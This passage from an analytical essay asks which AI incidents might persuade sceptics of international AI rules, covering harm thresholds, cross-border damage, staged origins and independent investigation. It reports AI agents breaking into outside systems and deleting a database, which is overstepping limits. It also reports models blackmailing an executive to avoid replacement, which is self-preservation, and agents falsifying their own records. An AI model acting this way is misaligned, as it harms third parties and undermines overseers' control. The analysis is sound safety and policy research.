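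But the IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011, and the World Health Organization existed in 2020. Institutions may be necessary for a fast agreement, but they can't explain why Chernobyl led to treaties within months and Three Mile Island and Fukushima didn't. Cross-border damage fits that pattern better, but so do other differences. By 2011, the conventions on notification and assistance were already in force, so there was less left to agree on after Fukushima. In 1986, the Soviet government also wanted to look more open after hiding the accident.

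Six cases can't separate these explanations, especially since people tend to choose famous ones. A disaster isn't always necessary either, since countries negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without one. The cases are more useful as counterexamples. Fukushima was a severe accident that didn't lead to a treaty, and even COVID-19, which did severe harm in every country, didn't lead to a strong one. Anyone who claims that a bad enough AI accident would inevitably lead to binding rules has to explain why AI would be different.

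### Legal thresholds for harm

Lawmakers have already had to decide how much harm makes an AI incident serious.

| Law | Main harm threshold |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same figures; the bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 used 100 people |
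| EU AI Act | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |

California's figures apply only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law also covers some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt as a result, that counts as a critical safety incident.

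An incident that only just meets the European threshold will not impress an opponent of international rules. Ordinary technologies such as cars kill people every day, and someone who sees AI as another ordinary technology will expect the same of AI.

The American threshold is much higher, but WannaCry suggests that it is still too low. In May 2017, this malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom, forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments and divert ambulances. It cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide, eight times California's figure if lost business counts as property damage, but no treaty followed. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed also expected to change their estimates very little after an AI disaster well above California's figures. However, they were estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe, and someone could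 want international rules to prevent much smaller harms.

Crossing a national threshold can even help the opponent, because it brings the incident under an existing law and lets them say that the system is working as designed. The American figures also do not depend on where the victims live. European rules for banks and other financial firms are closer to what a supporter needs, because they count an effect on two or more EU countries as one sign of a major computer failure.

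All these thresholds leave out incidents that people argue about. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach affecting 10,000 people and causing documented psychological harm would fall below both of California's figures. The Hugging Face breach was also far below them. The thresholds were meant to set when companies have legal duties, rather than when a sceptic should change their mind, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the laws.

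The number of deaths is a poor guide to an incident's political effect. Chernobyl had a large one, though it killed only about 30 people in the first few months. Voters notice when something stops working in their own lives. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. In 2015, hackers used a more sophisticated attack to cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but it drew little attention outside the security field.

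### When harm grows gradually

Severe damage is weaker evidence when it builds gradually, because each incident is close to what people already expected. Suppose damage from AI doubles every year, growing from $100 million to about $100 billion in ten years. Each year's damage is only twice the previous year's, so anyone who expected the trend to continue learns almost nothing from it. The same people would have been shocked if the damage had jumped from $100 million to $100 billion overnight.

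Combat robots may be an example of how people get used to a major change when it happens in small steps. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults using only machines, in which Russian soldiers surrendered to robots. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned vehicles. This would have sounded like science fiction twenty years ago, but it mostly appeared as defence-industry news because each step towards it had been small. People could get used to increasingly damaging cyberattacks in the same way.

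Some harms, which Gomez and colleagues call *standing conditions*, don't begin at a particular moment. According to OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For most of these people, nobody can tell whether they would have been well without the chatbot. The harm is also present in every country all the time, so a rule that called for an international response whenever harm crossed a border would always be in effect.

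Gomez and colleagues found that most AI laws assess one incident at a time and miss harm that adds up across incidents. At the peak, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour. Each image might be rated a minor or moderate harm on its own, even though the combined harm from millions of them is severe.

One proposal borrows a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud every year, so they set a tolerance in advance and act when losses exceed it. A government could do the same for AI by deciding now what rate of harm it would refuse to accept. This would also make harm harder to explain away, because an opponent who had agreed to the limit couldn't easily say later that the harm had merely grown as expected. But companies would first have to measure the same things. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness,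 while Anthropic counts conversations that might leave a user less able to think or act for themselves, so their figures can't be added together.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In the best-documented case of an AI agent crossing a border on its own, an internal OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI researchers had given it a routine research task on June 18, 2026, asking it to look into public spending on medicine. The public learned about the break-in from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York on September 24.

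Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site, which another agency, Services Australia, is responsible for.

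When the site blocked its requests, the agent looked for other ways in. It found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, took login credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

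OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

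Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and how OpenAI had sent the news unacceptable, and told Sam Altman so. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The damage seems to have been very small. Albanese said the breach was not malicious and there was no evidence of any harm, "But that doesn't mean that it's not serious" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). The headline of Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, mentioned three other government systems that the agent might have compromised, and investigators were still checking at the time.

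The Medicare breach is therefore a strong example of cross-border damage, though not of severe damage. It is evidence for the containment premise because an American company's software entered an Australian government server that nobody had told it to attack. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that AI companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow Australian rules. But the agent came from OpenAI's internal research and was not on sale in Australia, so conditions on selling AI there might not have applied to it.

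An opponent of a treaty has two good replies. The server accepted instructions from strangers without requiring a password, a flaw Australia could have fixed by itself. American law could also have protected Australians without a treaty by requiring OpenAI to control its research agents.

Australia's response was mostly national. The government ordered the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* from the prime minister's department (PM&C). The review covers reporting duties, criminal law and the government's own cyber security. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include considering mandatory reports of AI safety incidents and options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia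 Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that plans for a national AI safety regulator were moving ahead.

The breach also entered the international debate, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's mind. On September 21, just after Albanese heard about the breach, Australia joined a call by more than 20 countries for control of frontier AI, and the government used the breach to support that decision. But Albanese had argued for guardrails in July, and 64% of Australians polled in June said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. President Trump had already rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, as AAP's *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reported, and the American position did not change after the breach became public. A reporter in New York asked Albanese whether people might find the timing suspicious,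 since the news helped Australia's case at the United Nations.

### Other AI incidents

Most other AI incidents also lack one of the two features, and some lack both. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It was a disaster for the company and its customers, but it would not lead any government to negotiate a treaty.

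Another such summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, where they posted false information and disrupted the site. That crossed a border but did little harm. In a third case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that American models took on the live internet during British government tests that began in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. A British public body was running the American models, so it isn't obvious which country's rules had failed.

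The theft of data from Mexican government agencies was probably more harmful than any of these, but a human criminal directed it. The Hugging Face breach was serious for the company but minor for almost everyone else. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco, so an opponent can treat the breach as a matter between two American companies.

Gomez and colleagues recommend that governments assess incidents with the same root cause as a group, as European rules already require for computer failures at banks. The Hugging Face, Medicare and German wiki incidents all involved OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions, and together they affected people or institutions in at least three countries. Grouping them makes the cross-border damage harder to dismiss as a fluke, but it adds little to the case that the incidents were severe, because the total harm is still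 small.

### When the AI belongs to a rival

Australia and the United States are close allies, and Albanese could complain to Altman in person. Even so, a reporter at the press conference asked whether a state was behind the breach. If the agent had come from a Chinese laboratory, that would probably have been everyone's first question, and many people would not have believed the answer.

Even good evidence that an incident was an accident might not reassure the victim. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion from a rival country is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It then finds evidence that is ten times as probable if the intrusion was an accident as if it was an attack. The chance of an attack falls to about 9%, but defence ministries prepare for much less likely dangers.

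A government that believes it has been attacked will want to deter the next attack, and building more powerful AI is an obvious way to try. Cross-border damage, which should be the best evidence for common rules, could then speed up the AI race that supporters of those rules want to stop. Opponents who put national advantage first would take the incident as proof that their country has to win. The response to WannaCry partly followed this pattern. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, and the United States responded with criminal charges and sanctions.

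Chernobyl's fallout also crossed from one side of the Cold War to the other, but Western governments did not mistake it for an attack, because the Soviet Union suffered most. An AI accident would be similarly hard to mistake for an attack if it hurt the developer's own country first. This is one reason to take seriously Wilkinson and colleagues' view that a crisis affecting all the major powers equally offers the best chance of comprehensive rules. But COVID-19 killed huge numbers of Americans and Chinese and left their governments more suspicious of each other, so a shared crisis cannot be relied on to produce such rules.

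Open hostility can also lead to agreements. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose by letting one side quickly tell the other that an intrusion was an accident. But a government can only do that if it knows what its companies' agents have done, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into Medicare.

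## Spontaneous or staged origin

An incident can be severe and cross several borders, yet fail to persuade an opponent who thinks somebody staged it. Often somebody did, at least in part. Current AI models act only when a person or program gives them an input, so no harmful act is entirely unprompted. It is more useful to ask how much of the situation people designed, and whether the harm was part of that design. The table orders origins from most staged to most spontaneous.

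| Origin | Example | What it can show | Excuse that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario written to elicit bad behaviour | Anthropic's blackmail experiments, 2025 | The behaviour is possible, and some conditions trigger it | "You left it no choice" |
| Capability test whose effects escape into the real world | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | An AI with orders to attack a test target may attack real ones | "You told it to attack" |
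| Developer's internal use | Medicare breach, 2026 | The behaviour can arise from a harmless task | "The public never gets that version" |
| Ordinary public use | Deletion of PocketOS's database, 2026 | The behaviour occurs in products that people actually use | "The customer set it up badly" |

A designed experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it arises unprompted. A locksmith who picks a lock in a workshop shows that burglars could do the same, but nobody can calculate the burglary rate from that.

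### The blackmail experiments

The best-known written scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. Researchers gave 16 leading models the role of "Alex", an AI that managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, which the company no longer put first. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80, and the older GPT-4o in 15.

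Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with the plan. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, mentioned "hundreds of prompts" in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

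The researchers also ran a control version without the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what triggers blackmail, but it also helps the sceptic, because the models behaved well when they had no reason to misbehave.

### The criticism that experiments are contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they collected such anecdotes without checking how often these combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously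 prompting the signs they hoped to see.

The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which takes the risks of AI seriously, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility. One of its examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and used the web on the model's behalf.

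Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail experiments reveal little about how models would behave in a less contrived setting. They also think a menacing story can make an ordinary result look frightening. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. They argue that many scheming experiments have the same structure.

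The dessert comparison works well for experiments in which a model receives contradictory orders, but less well for the blackmail experiments, where no instruction asked for blackmail. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the experiments as a search for failures. Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in strange situations, so one clear case is enough to show that the training failed. Hubinger agreed that claims about how *likely* a behaviour is need proper controls. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Summerfield and colleagues mostly object to people treating proof that a behaviour is possible as a measure of how likely it is.

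The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the work unserious, tried making the scenario more realistic. In 30 runs of the new versions, Claude Opus 4 clearly resorted to blackmail only once, but it accepted its replacement in only about half. In others, it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical objections to the change. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result. Removing a line telling the model to consider its "ability to continue pursuing" its goals then changed the behaviour a great deal, although Lynch said the behaviour in Anthropic's own experiments persisted without that line. The contrived details seem to have affected how often and in what ways the model misbehaved more than whether it misbehaved at all.

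### How many attempts did it take?

Suppose a model does something alarming once in 10,000 runs. A team that runs it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing this, while a team that runs it 100,000 times almost certainly will. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but only the larger experiment is likely to make the news. One striking result therefore means little unless we know how many runs it took.

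Searching for an effective prompt creates the same problem. The 96% blackmail rate applies to a prompt the researchers found through a long search, not to all the prompts they tried. However, they tuned the prompts only on Claude models, and the same prompts then worked on most of the other companies' models. A fluke of the search would probably have disappeared when they changed the model.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay defending the blackmail experiments, suggests measuring how long people need to elicit a behaviour. This would make demonstrations much easier to compare. A behaviour that a typical user can trigger in five minutes is a more pressing problem than one that takes experts a month.

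The number of successes can also be misleading. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which AI models played chess against a strong program and sometimes "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the researchers' definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, some of which may have been just bad play.

### Anthropic's four incidents

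After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth, which had happened in January.

In every case, an outside company had built a test in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

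| Model | What it did | How it explained the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
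| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | Part of a simulation, until it realized otherwise and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon the task, could not because of another fault, and broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise |

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the four incidents. But neither total shows how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because it presumably had no chance in most of those runs. Estimating that rate would require comparing the incidents with other runs in which Claude had orders to hack, was stuck and could reach the internet.

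Selection can make good news misleading too. In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realized its target was real. Researchers then replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped in only about 5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop seems to have been lucky.

### Did these events arise spontaneously?

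There is a good argument that Claude's hacks were not spontaneous. People told Claude to attack a target and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website didn't prove that the exercise had gone wrong. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said that neither these hacks nor OpenAI's would have happened without prompting.

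The opposing argument is that nobody designed a situation in which Claude would attack real companies, and that a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain why it did. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs after about 1% of its actions.

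The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route.

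Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real and assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless browsing. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A clear rule about which systems were off limits might have prevented this incident.

The hacking in these incidents was staged, but the choice of real victims was not. The incidents are good evidence that an AI ordered to attack can attack the wrong people and ignore signs of its mistake, but much weaker evidence that an AI would attack anyone without such orders.

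The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents was more spontaneous than Claude's, although it also began with a hacking test. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents also had narrower instructions and recognized that the attack was out of scope. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years. An accident in a routine test is more like an industrial accident than a demonstration staged to make a point.

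In another variation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions online during British government tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The Medicare breach is the best example of a break-in with a spontaneous origin, because the agent's research task did not involve hacking. The deletion of PocketOS's database happened during ordinary commercial use, but it looks more like a terrible mistake than an attack. The most spontaneous incidents so far have therefore been less dramatic than the staged ones.

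Researchers can learn more by combining an incident with an experiment. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking tests, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be under normal conditions, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. But the simulation still lets researchers compare models, and the real incident shows that such behaviour also happens outside simulations.

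### When models suspect a test

All such experiments are harder to interpret if the model suspects that it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognize a test. If models behave better when they recognize one, a good result is weak reassurance. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in the rest. A safe model would pass every test, so a single pass favours safety by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

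In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. This suggests that the experiments may understate the danger. But in the 2026 simulations, the newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was fake. Suspicion of a test may make a model more careful in some situations and lead it to treat harmful actions as acceptable in others.

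A model's remarks about a test may also have little to do with why it acts as it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model can sort other conversations into tests and real ones without knowing whether its own conversation is a test.

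Still, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because much of its models' training takes place in simulated environments, which could bias them towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure. An opponent can reasonably attribute the incident to confusion, but that doesn't make a company whose database the model has entered any safer, and the same confusion could occur in ordinary use.

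### Who gains from an alarming event?

Suspicion of staging is more understandable when the people reporting an event benefit from the alarm. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A sceptic could take this as an admission that the experiment was propaganda. That aim doesn't make the results false, and anyone can rerun the experiments because Anthropic published the code. But it is a reason to ask which less visceral results got less publicity.

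Companies may also gain from real incidents. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, mocked Anthropic's July disclosure as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) accused commentators of uncritically accepting the industry's account of its own powerful agents. This criticism is about how people described the breach, and it could be right even if nobody staged anything.

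A company can also gain by making an incident sound less alarming. Anthropic at first put most of the blame on a configuration mistake and listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Its later explanation was less flattering to its models, but Anthropic also cited the incidents in support of a coordinated approach to pacing AI development. Because a company can gain either way, we can't infer from the existence of a motive whether it exaggerated or played down what happened.

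Campaigners for international rules have a simpler motive, since a frightening incident could help them win. Some already prepare for warning shots by drafting policies and planning whom to contact in the first 72 hours. One such group says it is not asking anyone to induce a warning shot, because these events are often tragedies and advocates should try to prevent them. Campaigners also have a practical reason not to stage one, since if they were caught, opponents could raise the same suspicion about every later incident, including real ones.

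## Independent verification

The people who report an AI incident often have something to gain from it, so it helps if someone else checks their account. But even honest investigators may repeat the company's errors if they see only what it gives them.

Independence has several parts:

- Access to raw records: the investigators read the original logs, not a summary by the developer.
- Control over scope: they decide which dates, systems and questions matter.
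- Freedom to publish: nobody else can remove or soften their findings.
- Separate funding: their income does not depend on the developer.
- Technical competence: they can understand the records and notice what is missing.
- Acceptance: people who distrust the developer, including rival governments, believe them.

Expertise and independence conflict in practice. The people who best understand the most capable AI models mostly work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or need those companies' permission to study the models.

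### The investigation at OpenAI

The work of Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face breach is probably the closest anyone has come to an independent investigation of a major AI incident.

| Test | Terms of the investigation | Did it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw records | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts and the contents of the main message board, all supplied by OpenAI | Mostly |
| Control over scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions | No |
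| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Partly |
| Separate funding | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | Mostly |
| Technical competence | Three specialists with six days, who left much of the reading to AI | Partly |
| Acceptance | Critics objected to the terms more than to the findings | Partly |

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, covering agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the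 board.

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) quote Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, as saying that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would probably have given a different account in their report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

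The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how well the company handled the incident. Anyone who blames the breach on corporate negligence needs answers to both questions, and much of the public evidence on them comes from OpenAI itself. Its admission that it missed some warnings is believable, because companies rarely invent evidence of their own carelessness, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it missed others.

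OpenAI's right to redact seems to have had a modest effect on the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about the training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. The two sides had agreed to disclose, in a statement at the front, any important removals that the text did not acknowledge, and according to that statement there were none.

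Although METR did not need OpenAI's money, it needed OpenAI's permission and will need it again. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot know what a team without that worry would have written.

### Using a suspect to read the evidence

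Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could not read them all themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice mistakes in it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first Sol agent to review the proposal did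 not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. A reader of the report asked whether the investigators could have used a rival company's model, which might have made different mistakes.

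Shared weaknesses like this can greatly reduce how much two reports prove together. Two independent reports, each with a 5% chance of being false, allow a likelihood ratio of up to 400. Add a 1% chance that some flaw in OpenAI's records made both reports false, and the limit falls to about 80. An opponent of international rules who starts with 1% confidence that the reports are true can then reach only 45%, instead of 80%.

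### Critics and defenders

Jackson and Ford called the investigators some of the most respected people in their field and credited OpenAI for inviting them. But they objected that the company, with all its incentives, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering to be investigated.

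In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whom to invite next time. The same reader thought the investigators had done a great job under the circumstances. Another reader also found the restrictions surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient.

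In their defence, the investigators say that early outside access is very valuable and that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming at a busy time. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their findings give that view some support, because they contradicted part of what OpenAI said in July about the agents' motives.

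Most of these critics already take the dangers of AI seriously and feared that the report was too gentle on OpenAI. An opponent of international rules could make the opposite complaint, since METR and Redwood Research both exist because of concern about dangerous AI, and Cotra called the breach a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but they would have been harder for either side to dismiss if the team had also included a security specialist who saw the breach as an ordinary containment failure.

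OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They may have done excellent work, but a sceptic who distrusts OpenAI has little reason to trust advisers that OpenAI chose.

### Investigating root causes

METR had asked for much more than it got. On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it proposed that companies keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

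A full investigation would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned at the time, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

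METR also suggests *ablation tests*, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and check whether it still misbehaves. This applies the but-for test to training. If a model trained without a certain set of hacking tasks no longer attacks outsiders, those tasks were probably a cause. If it still does, something else is causing the attacks. These tests could be very expensive for a large model, but researchers could try them on smaller ones first.

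METR thinks all this could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower investigations publish the basic facts first. The work at OpenAI fits that description. The three investigators had transcripts and interviews but could not run the research model, and their scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

### The air-crash model

The most common comparison is to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. One LessWrong commenter wanted "NTSB-level access" for AI investigators. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate rogue AI incidents.

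The NTSB does well on most of the tests. Congress funds it and in 1974 separated it from the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it might have to criticize. It can subpoena records, decides what to examine, and publishes its own conclusions. It cannot fine anyone or write regulations, so it has less reason to defend past decisions. It also brings in the companies, because nobody else knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. Company engineers help gather facts under the board's direction but have no part in deciding the cause.

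An NTSB for AI would need the equivalent of a flight recorder. The law requires airliners to carry recorders that survive a crash and that the crew cannot rewrite afterwards. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified parts of their own records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, recommends specifying what data AI developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

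Legal independence may also be harder to create than it was in 1974. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues for a new AI regulator but thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to stop a president from dismissing the regulator's members without good cause. A president could publicly promise not to do so, but nobody could enforce the promise. President Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in May 2025.

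Even an excellent investigator may not persuade a foreign government. In 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off the coast of Massachusetts, killing all 217 people aboard. Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation, and the board concluded that the relief first officer had put the plane into its dive. Egyptian officials, working from the same flight recorders, rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault.

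### The two Chernobyl reports

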